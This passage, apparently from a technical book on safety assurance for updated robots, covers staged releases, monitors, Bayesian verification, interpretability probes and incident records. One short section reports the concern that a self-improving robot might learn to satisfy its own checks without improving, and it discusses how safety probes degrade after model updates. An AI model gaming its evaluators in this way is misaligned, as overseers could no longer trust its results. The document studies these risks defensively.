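No test workshop contains everything that customers' workshops do, so the maker should also release the update in stages. The procedure in Yang and colleagues begins with a *shadow run*, in which the new version receives live sensor data and computes what it would do while the old version stays in control. This can reveal slow responses and odd decisions without risk to anyone, but not the consequences of the new version's actions, because the robot never carries them out. Next, the maker releases the new version to a few robots, and engineers compare them with the rest. If a measurement crosses a threshold the engineers set beforehand, those robots go back to the old version.

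Engineers must decide how many failures will stop a release. Suppose three robots get version 13, each does 200 jobs a day, and version 12 fails in 1% of jobs. If version 13 fails at the same rate, engineers should expect six failures a day. If they stop the release at twelve, they will stop it by chance on about 2% of days. But if version 13 fails twice as often, they will stop it on only a little more than half of days. Over a week, the same robots do 4,200 jobs, and engineers should expect 42 failures at the old rate or 84 at the doubled rate. A weekly limit of 60 would distinguish between the two rates more than 99% of the time.

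Testing on three robots reveals little about serious but rare failures. If version 13 injured someone once in 10,000 jobs, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing an injury that week. A count makes no sense as a stopping rule for such failures, so a single injury or near miss should stop the release. Engineers need to write these rules down before the release starts, because a team that has spent three months on a version will otherwise find reasons to ignore a day of bad results.

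Which robots get an update first matters as much as how many do. Three robots that work the day shift in tidy workshops will not encounter floors left wet by the night cleaner or the school groups that visit on Fridays. Makers often prefer friendly customers for early releases, but they should include some difficult ones.

### Gates, rollback and what they miss

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested such safeguards on a simulated pair of arms that had to put a peg into a hole. They trained the arms repeatedly and, three times in each of four runs, replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights.

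In one set of runs, a program tested each new version before installing it. It gave the new and current versions 30 fresh attempts each and accepted the new one if its average score was no more than 10% lower. This test stopped all twelve damaged versions, but the damage had lowered their scores by between 16% and 36%, which made rejection almost certain. The test also rejected 22.5% of the versions that nobody had damaged. It rejected none of these in two runs, and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of the rejected versions may have been worse, since ordinary training can also go wrong, but the experiment can't show which rejections were mistakes.

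In another set of runs, the program installed every version and went back to the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. This caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and raised no false alarms. The three misses all came in the same run, with drops of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, which were within the tolerance. This method detects a damaged version only after it has taken control, which for the workshop robot would mean while it is operating near people. A maker who has to choose should therefore prioritize the gate over rollback.

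Both safeguards compare a new version with recent ones, which lets small losses add up. If each release may perform 10% worse than the one before, five releases can reduce performance to 59% of its original level (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) without any being rejected. The maker should also compare each candidate with one fixed older version, such as the one the notified body examined.

Returning to an older version (*rollback*) needs its own test. The maker has to restore everything that changed together. If version 13 came with a new monitor threshold, restoring version 12's network without its threshold produces an untested combination. The robot may also have added entries to its object list in a format that version 12 can't read. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, restoring an old module did not restore its record of past scores, so the module could keep comparing itself with the version that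 had been removed.

Even a complete rollback doesn't recreate the old situation. The workshop may have changed since version 12 last ran, and people who have got used to version 13 will have to adjust again. Luo and colleagues say that restoring software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. It doesn't heal an injured mechanic either, so rollback can limit the harm from a bad release but can't replace testing.

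### Watching the robot at work

After the release, runtime monitors do most of the checking. The simplest compare a measurement with a written limit, such as a maximum speed of 0.3 metres per second near a person. Others use a second network to assess from video whether a task is going well, or treat the policy's uncertainty as a warning sign.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, from human reviewers to internal signals such as a policy's uncertainty. It found that checks that use few resources and can be run early and often tend to be weaker evidence of whether the robot is doing its job. A policy's uncertainty is available at every moment with almost no extra computation, but a policy can be confident and wrong. A person who watches a recording usually knows whether the robot did what the mechanic wanted, but can't watch every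 robot all day. Written rules use few resources and can be very reliable if the measurements behind them are right.

Another problem is that a monitor that can intervene may protect people by making the robot useless. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer that could change or block each action before the robot performed it. The layer removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five of their six tasks, and 34.9% on the sixth. They found that it did this by discarding the robot's whole action on 75% to 100% of steps, because a forbidden zone lay across the middle of the work area. With the layer on, the robot completed no tasks.

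That zero is weak evidence by itself, because without the layer, robots succeeded at only one of the tasks, and only 2% of the time. The discarded actions are better evidence. The researchers also found a wiring fault in their original code. The layer never received the gripper's position and used zero for all three coordinates, a point that happened to lie inside the forbidden zone. They measured violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its work, so all the results looked good despite the fault.

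Two checks would have exposed these faults. Engineers can replay a task they know to be safe and confirm that the monitor allows it. They can also compare the position the monitor receives with the position the robot reports. Both checks take minutes, so a maker can repeat them after every update.

### When there is no release to test

A robot that adjusts its grasping weights after each dropped part has no fixed version to test. Its weights may change several times during a 25-hour test, so the result would apply to weights it no longer uses. If the maker has 400 such robots, they will gradually become 400 different systems, each needing its own trials.

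If a robot learns while it works, its maker can test the learning procedure instead of its results. This works if the maker can prove that the procedure stays inside a safe region, but a good past record is not enough. Qin and colleagues ran the same training procedure three times, changing only the random numbers, and the best success rates were 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%. The maker can also have the robot collect its changes and adopt them only after a check, as KnowBody does between tasks. Learning then becomes a series of small releases, and the more there are, the less thoroughly the maker can test each one. For changes that neither method covers, the evidence has to come from monitoring the robot while it works.

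#### Bayesian runtime verification

In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), the robot recalculates its chances of meeting its requirements as it works. Engineers first model the mission as a set of states, such as "inspecting" and "cleaning", with a rate for each move between states. The exact rates are unknown, so the robot estimates them by combining the engineers' prior beliefs with what it observes.

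For an event that happens regularly, such as dropping a part, the estimated rate is

(n + t₀λ₀) / (t + t₀)

where n is the number of events in t hours of use, λ₀ is the engineers' initial estimate, and t₀ is the number of hours of observation that they think this estimate is worth. Since engineers are seldom sure about λ₀ and t₀, the method takes a range for each. Suppose they expect the workshop robot to drop between 0.01 and 0.02 parts an hour, and consider that belief worth 50 to 100 hours. The robot then drops five parts in 100 hours. The lowest estimate is (5 + 100 × 0.01)/(100 + 100) = 0.03 and the highest is (5 + 50 × 0.02)/(100 + 50) = 0.04.

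Catastrophic damage needs another method, because ideally the robot never observes any. The engineers judge only how likely it is that the rate of such damage lies in each of a few broad bands. The program takes every probability distribution that fits those judgments, updates it for the hours that have passed without damage, and reports the lowest and highest estimates of the rate. A model checker, like the one in Gordon's rover example, then uses all these ranges to calculate a range for a property of the whole mission, such as the probability of finishing safely.

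Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet. The robot should clean as many chains as it can while keeping the risk of catastrophic failure to at most 5% and having enough energy left. At the third chain, it had eight possible plans for the rest of the mission that met these limits. Its first attempt to clean the chain failed, which used up energy and lowered its estimate of how reliably it could clean, so only seven plans remained. After a second failure there were five, and the third attempt succeeded. If no acceptable plan had included this chain, the robot would have skipped it.

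The check has to be quick enough to run between attempts, but each additional chain doubles the number of plans to search. Six chains were manageable, but a mission with thirty would need a different way of searching. The demonstration follows only one simulated mission, so it shows that the method runs but doesn't establish how often its probabilities are right.

The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. In the dropped-parts example, the range of 0.03 to 0.04 drops per hour reflects only the engineers' different starting beliefs. The count of five drops in 100 hours could easily have been higher or lower by chance, and a standard 95% interval based on the count alone runs from about 0.016 to 0.117 per hour.

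The bigger difficulty for a robot that keeps learning is that the formula assumes a constant rate. Suppose the robot drops ten parts in its first 1,000 hours, then learns something harmful and drops four in the next 20. The overall rate rises only from 0.010 to about 0.014 drops per hour, although the robot now drops parts twenty times as often as before. Because a long, good record hides a recent change, engineers should restart the count after an update and treat the old record as a prior belief worth far fewer hours than it took to collect. If the robot changes all the time, they have to decide how quickly to discount old hours, which they can't work out from the data.

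#### A monitor that orders retraining

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues at a US Navy research centre studied systems in which the monitor also triggers the learning. They wanted a system that could track aircraft on a ship's deck as conditions change, but their experiments used the much simpler problem of recognising handwritten digits that gradually rotate.

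Several small networks classify each image. In use, nobody supplies the right answers, so the system can't measure its accuracy. Instead, it calculates *trust scores*, such as how closely an image resembles the training examples and how far the network's first choice is ahead of its second. If the scores fall too low, the monitor can alert a person, start retraining or shut the system down. The system keeps a reserve set of weights alongside the set being trained. It replaces the reserve only if the new weights meet the performance standards, and a setting can require human approval.

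A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees recognised all the test digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120. When the digits rotated quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When they rotated slowly, retraining with rapid replacement of old examples kept accuracy higher for longer, and the monitor raised an alarm for the systems that were adapting slowly or not at all. Each result is an average of only three runs. It is also unclear how slow the slow rotation was, because the paper gives 10 degrees per step for the fast trials and 5 to 20 for the slow ones.

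Trust scores rose and fell with accuracy in these trials, but they can also rise when the system learns a mistake. The system adds images to its training data when it is confident about their labels. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If the system confidently labels it "9" and trains on it, later upside-down sixes will resemble the training examples more closely, and their trust scores will go up even though the labels are wrong. Goodman and colleagues also keep a separate test set to detect forgetting, which helps with digits in their original positions but can't show whether a new image was labeled correctly. In the workshop, a mechanic would have to label a sample of recent pictures from time to time to catch these errors.

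#### Assumption-alignment tracking

A monitor can also watch the conditions that the robot's programs rely on, rather than the robot's performance. In *assumption-alignment tracking*, engineers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making and write a small checker for each. For the workshop robot, the assumptions might be that the map matches the shelves, that the wheels don't slip, and that images arrive twenty times a second. Each checker reports how well its assumption currently holds. The robot predicts whether it will succeed by comparing these readings with those from earlier jobs whose results it knows.

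Suppose a delivery robot has reached its destination on 99% of trips with little wheel slip and on 80% of trips with a lot. When its wheels start slipping, it can warn the mechanic before a delivery fails and give wheel slip as the reason. A monitor that only counts failed deliveries would detect the problem only after several failures.

This approach suits the maintenance of an assurance case, because the case already contains many of the assumptions. But it misses assumptions that people don't know they are making, because nobody writes checkers for those. Updates can also make the stored experience wrong. If the maker installs a route planner that copes well with slipping wheels, the old records will still predict failure on one trip in five. If the new planner depends on something the old one ignored, such as accurate shelf heights, there may be no checker for it. The maker therefore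 has to review the list of assumptions with each update and mark the old records with the version that produced them.

### Who checks the monitor?

All these methods shift some trust from the robot to its monitor, and retraining a network can make a monitor unreliable even if the monitor hasn't changed, as the threshold example showed. Some monitors also change by design. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts failures in a fleet of robots and alerts people to step in. It relaxes its alarm thresholds as the robots' policies improve. This spares people needless interruptions, but each relaxation updates a safety component and depends on a judgement that the policies have improved.

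Zhou and colleagues argue that a robot's checking procedure can't be the only test of changes to itself, because it might learn to meet its own standard without improving. They want an independent evaluator with tests that the robot can't read, train on or alter. The evaluator has to add tests as the robot encounters new tasks, after which old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. To compare versions, it can rerun earlier ones on the larger set or keep part of the set fixed. Keeping part fixed usually takes less work for a maker with years of releases, but engineers who see the results often enough will end up designing for those tests.

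For the workshop robot, the independent check could be staged hazards, with a dummy placed in the lane, behind a trolley or half hidden by a shelf. By the 3/n rule, the monitor has to catch 300 of them without a miss to support a claim that it misses at most 1%. Recordings can replace many staged hazards as long as the monitor only has to recognise what it sees. But recordings from version 12 contain version 12's mistakes, and version 13 may fail in ways the monitor has never encountered. Some hazards should therefore come from people trying to find something the monitor will overlook.

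It also helps to change the robot and its monitor in separate releases. Engineers can then judge a new action policy with a monitor they have already tested, or try a new monitor on behaviour they know. They can't separate the changes when a retrained perception network feeds both the policy and the monitor, which is a good reason to give the monitor its own sensor.

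## Making the robot's internal state readable to engineers and inspectors

Suppose the workshop robot drives past a mechanic at full speed at 10:42 one morning, a week after an update. It doesn't hit him, but the maker's engineer has to find out why it didn't slow down, and an inspector may later want to check her explanation. Both need to know what information the robot had about the lane and how it used that information.

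Software can look up information that a robot stores explicitly. If the information is inside a neural network, engineers need tools that estimate what the network holds, and an update may break those tools.

### Questions about explicit knowledge

A robot's current map and object list don't show what they contained earlier. KnowRob, a knowledge system from the University of Bremen, can preserve that history. It stores facts about objects, places and actions in a formal language. It also keeps *episodic memories*, detailed recordings that link a robot's movements to their purpose, their effects and the camera images from that moment. People can query such recordings through openEASE, a web service built on KnowRob.

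A KnowRob query describes something and leaves a blank for the system to fill in. For the workshop robot, an engineer might write

`entity(Part, [an, object, [type, bearing], [bin, 22]])`

and get the answer `Part = bearing_7`. She could also ask which bin the robot had on record for that bearing at 10:42, and which image the entry came from.

An inspector has to be careful when KnowRob answers "no", because it uses the logic language Prolog, which treats anything it cannot prove as false. If she asks whether there was a person in the lane, "no" may mean only that KnowRob has no record of one. KnowRob also calculates some answers when somebody asks, instead of looking them up. If the maker has since updated the program that calculates whether the robot can reach a shelf, KnowRob may use the new program to answer a question about last week.

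Agent programs make the robot's decisions readable as well as its facts. Fisher and colleagues, who proposed the self-certifying architecture described earlier, have long favoured writing an autonomous system's top-level decisions this way. The program has *beliefs*, which are statements it currently treats as true, as well as goals, rules, and *intentions*, which are the plans it has committed to. One rule might be "if the goal is to deliver a part and a person is in the lane, wait". If an engineer asks why the robot stopped at 10:40, the answer could be "Goal: deliver bearing_7. Belief: person in lane. Rule 3: wait." The program used these items to make the decision, so nobody has to guess the reason.

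Engineers can also verify the same program. Ten yes-or-no beliefs have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model checker can confirm that the program never selects full speed in any combination that includes the belief that a person is near. Like the earlier proofs about the speed controller, this check doesn't cover mistakes by the perception network, which supplies the beliefs.

Most controllers are not agent programs, but in 2017 Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah showed how to generate answers to questions about an ordinary controller's logic by observing it at work. Programmers supply short phrases for relevant facts, such as "a person is in the lane", "my battery is low" and "I am carrying a part". To answer "When do you wait?", the method collects the situations in which the robot waited and looks for the shortest description that fits those situations and no others.

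There are eight combinations of three facts: whether a person is in the lane, whether the battery is low, and whether the robot is carrying a part. Suppose the robot waited in all four combinations that include a person in the lane and drove on in the other four. Battery and load then make no difference, so when asked when it waits, the robot answers, "I wait when a person is in the lane." If the next version also waits in an empty lane when its battery is low and it is carrying a part, its answer adds "or when my battery is low and I am carrying a part." An engineer who asks both versions the same question can therefore find an unannounced change in the logic.

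The answers cover only situations that somebody has observed and can use only phrases that programmers supplied. If the robot waits because of glare on its camera, but no phrase for glare exists, the answer will name something else that tends to occur with glare.

The assumption checkers described earlier can also produce readable statements. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich had a simulated robot explain its progress as it arranged nine blocks on a table. At one point the robot put its chance of success at about 0.05 and reported that it would have been 0.75 if an assumption about gripping had held. A few steps later the assumption held, and the estimate rose to about 0.75. The model that produced these estimates learned from only 47 trials. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves. They acknowledge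 that they already knew what labels such as "setup_grippable" meant, but an inspector wouldn't know.

### Tools for reading a network

A *probe* is a small classifier that engineers train to read one fact from a network's activations. They run the network on examples where they know the answer, such as whether the gripper is holding a part, and record the activations each time. Then they fit a formula that separates the two cases, usually a weighted sum:

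s = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a fixed offset. If s is above zero, the probe reports that the gripper is holding a part. A real z has thousands of numbers, but suppose it has only two, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights 2 and −1 and offset −1. Then s = 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, so the probe reports a part. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network.

Engineers have to choose the fact before they can fit a probe. With a *sparse autoencoder* they don't. This is a second network that describes the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. A common form of training minimises

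‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ẑ is the rebuilt version of z, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The reason for doing this, according to *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is that raw activations tend to mix several concepts, whereas a feature often corresponds to a single one. Engineers name each feature by looking at when it is active. If a feature becomes active whenever the gripper approaches a steel plate, somebody still has to decide whether it stands for "metal", "shiny" or "about to grasp".

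For a question that engineers can state in advance, an ordinary probe is probably a better tool than a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that, in tests on language models, adding probes built on autoencoder features to a set of ordinary methods slightly reduced performance when there was plenty of balanced training data. Autoencoders are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them to compare different kinds of robot model, on the grounds that probes alone provide no reusable set of features for the comparison.

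### Probes on robot models

Most of this research on robots concerns *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The field is young. A weighted-sum probe requires concepts to correspond to simple directions in a model's activations, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes these models as "largely unexplored" in this respect.

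Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, fitted probes to OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. In ten simulated tasks, a robot arm picked up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The researchers recorded five successful attempts at each task and used the simulator to label facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the gripper is holding the bowl". They fitted two probes to each of the model's 33 layers, one for objects and one for actions. The probes were more than 90% accurate for most layers.

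A live display connected to the best layers shows the camera image beside a list of facts, with newly true ones in green and newly false ones in red. After a task, an engineer can move a slider back to any earlier step. The facts also go to a reasoning program, which can detect contradictions such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. Such a contradiction could come from the robot's network or from the probes, so an engineer would have to check both.

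The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks. If a fact is true in 5% of images, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but did not otherwise balance the data. They also say the tasks were too similar, since most objects stayed in place and the arm always moved a bowl to the plate. A classifier given only the time elapsed in the task might guess fairly well when the gripper was holding the bowl.

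These tests can't show accident investigators what the probes would report when the robot is wrong. The labels described the simulated world, and every recorded attempt succeeded, so the robot's information presumably matched the facts nearly all the time. To learn how the probes behave when it doesn't, engineers need recordings of mistakes, such as a gripper closing on nothing while the policy continues as if it held a part.

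Engineers can also use a probe as a runtime monitor, as *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes for π0.5, another vision-language-action model. The probe then becomes a safety component that the maker has to test like any other monitor.

### Present, used and correctly displayed

A display that shows "person in lane: yes" encourages people to assume that the robot will slow down. That assumption is safe only if the network holds this information, the robot acts on it, and the display reports it correctly, and each of these conditions needs its own test.

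| Question | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network hold the fact? | Fit a probe and try it on new recordings | The probe may pick up something that usually accompanies the fact |
| Does the robot act on it? | Change the activations or the instruction and watch the robot | The change may disturb other things too |
| Does the display report it correctly? | Compare it with known cases, including ones where the robot was wrong | An update may have changed the network since engineers fitted the probe |

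Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a large gap between the information robot models encode and the information they act on. They studied five vision-language-action models and one model without language, over more than 420,000 attempts, nearly all simulated. They gave the models correct instructions, empty ones, ones that named the wrong object, and ones that told the robot not to do the task. In every model that takes instructions, a probe on the later layers distinguished these categories with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts when told not to, compared with 86.7% when asked to do it.

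By itself, the probe result shows that an instruction's wording reaches the model's later layers, but not that the model represents its meaning. A program that only searched for the word "don't" could also identify many of the negative instructions.

The models do use language to some extent. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene left the goal open, and from 91.0% to 31.6% where the objects in view made it clearer. Grant and colleagues conclude that most of the models rely on the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't make the goal clear. So an inspector who tests whether a robot obeys "stop" or "not that one" in one easy scene can't assume the result holds elsewhere.

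To test what the activations do, the researchers recorded them during one task and inserted them while the robot was doing another. With π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. This is not very surprising, because they inserted the activations at every step into the last two of the 18 layers that generate movement, which is close to playing back the recorded movements. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how the model normally chooses a task.

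In a follow-up on a real UR10e arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. The arm reached for the object's new position on its own, but when they inserted the recorded activations, it reached for the old position in all 50 trials. The late activations therefore encoded a location rather than an object. A display based on them would have been wrong in all 50 trials if it showed "reaching for the plush toy", but right if it showed "reaching for this spot on the table".

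Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and found features in them for 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. Switching off a single feature had no effect on the robot in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, probably because several features represent each concept. An engineer who monitors only one "person" feature may therefore miss people whom the network represents with other features.

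A good reconstruction score for the autoencoder isn't enough either. In one version, the researchers averaged π0.5's activations over 50 steps of planned movement before training the autoencoder. It reconstructed these averages with an error of at most 5%, but when the researchers put the reconstructions back into the model, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The lost information included the difference between approaching an object and having finished with it. On three of the other models, a gentler way of putting the reconstructions back avoided the collapse, so the size of the drop also depends on the method used to test them.

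Companies have begun to sell this kind of analysis. Goodfire's *Real understanding before real-world deployments* says the company helped a robotics team trace unstable behaviour to "brittle internal features" and found that the model was not using many of its earlier camera images. It also says customers can correct a deployed robot's behaviour without retraining. Goodfire doesn't name the robot or give any figures, so a maker considering the service should ask for results on its own model.

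### Rechecking the reading tool after an update

A probe works only as long as the network encodes the fact in the same way. Suppose retraining swaps the two activations in the earlier example, so that holding a part now gives 0.3 and 0.8. The old probe calculates 0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.2 and reports an empty gripper. The network still encodes the fact, and a probe with its two weights swapped would read it correctly.

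This might not be noticeable in the robot's behaviour. Such a swap doesn't have to change what the network computes, so the new version could pass every regression test while the engineer's display shows nonsense.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often probes get worse when a model is updated. He fitted probes to two language models for four purposes, such as detecting harmful requests or personal information, then applied the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update. He scored them by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. He counted how often the AUC fell by at least 0.05 across 2,520 combinations of model, purpose, update, layer and training sample.

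| Update | Combinations with a large drop | Combinations with a final AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the model's numbers less precisely (three families of method) | 0.8% to 3.3% | None |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 43% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning on top of a less precise model | 54% | 13.75% |

What the probe was meant to detect mattered almost as much. Large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from safe requests that resemble them. The 57% includes changes in precision, which were nearly harmless. Duan's counts imply that for fine-tuning alone, the personal-information figure is more than 80%.

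Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reported a much more reassuring result. He fitted probes to detect harmful requests in four language models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

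A turn of 30 degrees does less damage than it may seem to. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are d widths apart, and nothing else has changed, the old probe keeps cos 30° ≈ 87% of that distance. The AUC is

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

so a probe that would have scored 0.93 if engineers had refitted it would score about 0.90. On the successors trained to reason, the old probes lost even less than the angles predicted, probably because part of the turn was in directions that the probes ignore. A maker therefore can't judge a probe by the angle and has to test it.

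The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos took his main examples from XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones that use the same alarming words. Duan used the same set for his refusal probe, the most stable of his four, so Tsatsos may have tested a kind of fact that survives updates well. Nobody yet knows whether "person behind a trolley" survives as well as harmful requests do or as badly as personal information does. Both studies used language models. Many robot models contain a language model, but engineers retrain it on movements as well as text.

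A probe with a steady AUC can still become unreliable, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold engineers choose. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the successors trained to reason, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%. Changing the data did more harm. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another collection. A robot's probes might have the same problem when its workshop starts stocking new kinds of parts, even if the network hasn't been updated.

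Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results too. Tsatsos describes earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on one language model preserved 98.85% of the performance of that model's chat version, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat version itself. With another pair of models, the first model's autoencoder reconstructed the second model's activations poorly. A second research group found that features from the original model stayed relevant after fine-tuning but became active in different patterns. This may be worse for an inspector than an obvious failure, because the display keeps showing the same feature name while the feature's meaning shifts.

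After each update, the maker should replay a fixed set of labelled recordings through the new network and compare the old probe's readings with the labels, using the same threshold as on the deployed robot. If the old probe fails, engineers can fit a fresh one to the new network. If the fresh probe works, the network still encodes the fact, but differently. If it also fails, the update may have removed the fact, and the maker should worry about the robot as well as the display. In Duan's tests, fresh probes recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also reports that, in a smaller set of tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 stale cases that needed repair, without new labels. A maker could try realignment first, but should still check the result against labelled recordings.

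Some developers train the network itself to output readable statements. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, trains robot skills that output both a movement and a prediction of its effects, such as whether the robot will be holding a book. A planner uses these predictions to track progress and to recover when something goes wrong, so they affect what the robot does. The maker still has to test the predictions after each update, but this only requires comparing them with what happened.

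### Records for reconstructing a decision

The engineer investigating the 10:42 incident can use these tools only if the robot kept the right data. A *state record* should contain enough to reconstruct a past decision.

| What to record | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software, networks and probes, with a digital fingerprint of each file | Another version may decide differently, and a probe is valid only for the network it was tested on |
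| The map, object list and rules at that moment | The robot or the maker may have edited them since |
| Camera images, laser scans and the mechanic's request, with times | The decision depended on them |
| The policy's memory of earlier attempts, and any random numbers it used | Identical networks can act differently without them |
| Labels, scores, monitor outputs and thresholds | They show which component changed the outcome |
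| The commanded movement, the measured movement and any human intervention | The arm or wheels may not have done what the software ordered |

EU machinery law already requires some of this for certain robots, as described earlier, but the legal minimum would not always be enough to rerun a decision.

The robot can save a complete copy of its map and object list once a day and record each later change with its time and source, which is less wasteful than copying everything every second. A program can then rebuild the state as it was at any moment. The source matters because an engineer who reads that the lane was clear would want to know whether the robot saw this, inferred it or merely expected it. Quartey's system for keeping a robot's model of the world up to date distinguishes between changes known from the plan, changes inferred from images, and changes accepted for use in later tasks.

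Images take up most of the space. At 20 images a second and 200 kilobytes each, one camera produces 4 megabytes a second, or about 115 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift. Activations can add a lot too. In OpenVLA, the activations from all 33 layers at a single input position take about 270 kilobytes, and the model processes many positions for every movement. The maker usually doesn't need to store activations, because engineers can recalculate them from the inputs, the random numbers and the exact network. However, a different computer may round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change the output from "wait" to "go". The robot should therefore also save its original outputs, so that engineers can check whether the replay matches.

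A *robot event recorder* limits storage by keeping full data only from around important moments. It keeps overwriting a short recording, perhaps the last 30 seconds, and makes a permanent copy when something triggers it. For the camera in this example, 30 seconds takes 120 megabytes. Cars have for years had similar recorders that save data such as speed and braking from around the time of a crash. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to record its sensor data and internal status.

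The maker has to choose carefully which events make the recorder save data. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus defect, so a recorder that saved data only after a crash would have kept nothing about it. The workshop robot's recorder should also save data when the robot brakes hard, when a monitor raises an alarm and when any mechanic presses a button. These triggers would still not capture a near miss that nobody noticed, so the robot should also save some random periods of ordinary work. The recorder needs its own power supply and should keep running if the main computer crashes. Its records should show whether anyone has edited them, because the maker may have a financial interest in what they contain.

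Engineers can use a good record to test explanations as well as read them. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier system called Debrief, which stored a software agent's internal state throughout a mission. To explain a decision, Debrief went back to the agent's state at that moment and changed one aspect at a time to find out which ones affected the decision.

The engineer can do the same for 10:42. Suppose the mechanic pressed the button, and the saved record shows that the robot was running version 13 and that its perception network labelled him "trolley". She replays the same images through version 12, which labels him "person". Then she changes only the label in version 13's record to "person" and reruns the speed controller, which slows the robot to 0.3 metres per second. The controller therefore responds correctly to the right label, and the fault lies in the retrained perception network.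 If the maker had deleted version 12 after releasing version 13, she could not have shown that the update introduced the fault.

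## Showing coworkers what the robot knows now

People who work beside the robot need only a small part of its internal state, but they need to see it at a glance. When the robot didn't slow down at 10:42, it was three metres from the mechanic in the lane and driving at 1.5 metres per second, so he had about two seconds to decide whether to jump aside. He couldn't query a log or fit a probe in that time, whereas the maker's engineer can take all afternoon to work out why the robot didn't slow down.

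### What the person has to decide

It is better for designers to choose that part based on the decisions people make than on the data the robot happens to hold. European guidance on machinery is similar. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, the ergonomics standard EN 614-1 calls for analyzing people's tasks so that the machine suits their capabilities, limitations and needs.

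| Decision | What the mechanic needs to know | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stand clear? | Where the robot will go next, and whether it has detected him | One or two seconds |
| Stop it? | Whether it is about to do something harmful | About a second |
| Correct it? | Which part or shelf it has chosen | A few seconds, before the gripper closes |
| Step in and help? | What it is unsure of or waiting for | Half a minute or more |
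| Give it this job at all? | Which tasks this version is approved for | As long as he likes |

The robot should show what it has detected, what it will do next, what it is unsure of, and which tasks its current version is approved for. A robot can detect a person without slowing down, so the display should show "slowing" only when the speed controller has ordered a lower speed.

People also need to know what the robot is waiting for, because they often can't guess. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon describes a humanoid called BERT 2 that hands parts to a person. It lets go only if its sensors show, within a time limit, that the person is looking at the part, pulling on it and touching it. If the person pulls while looking away to talk to a colleague, the robot will hold on, and the person will probably pull harder. A message such as "Look at the part to take it" would quickly solve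 the problem.

### Ways of showing it

The table compares the main ways to convey this information.

| Means | Speed | Detail | Load on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on the robot | A glance, even from a distance | A few states | Low, once people know the signals |
| Speech | Reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but a sentence takes seconds | One or two facts | High if the robot talks often |
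| Screen | A second or two for a short line | High | People must look away from their work |
| Projection on the floor | A glance | A path or a zone | Low, but hard to see in bright light |
| Augmented reality (graphics that a headset places over the view of the room) | A glance, for anyone wearing the headset | High | Competes with the room itself |
| Answers to questions | Slow | As much as the robot has recorded | None until somebody asks |

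No single row covers all five decisions. Lights and floor projections suit the first two, while a mechanic who wants to know whether the robot may carry glass tubes can walk over and read a screen.

### The CoBots

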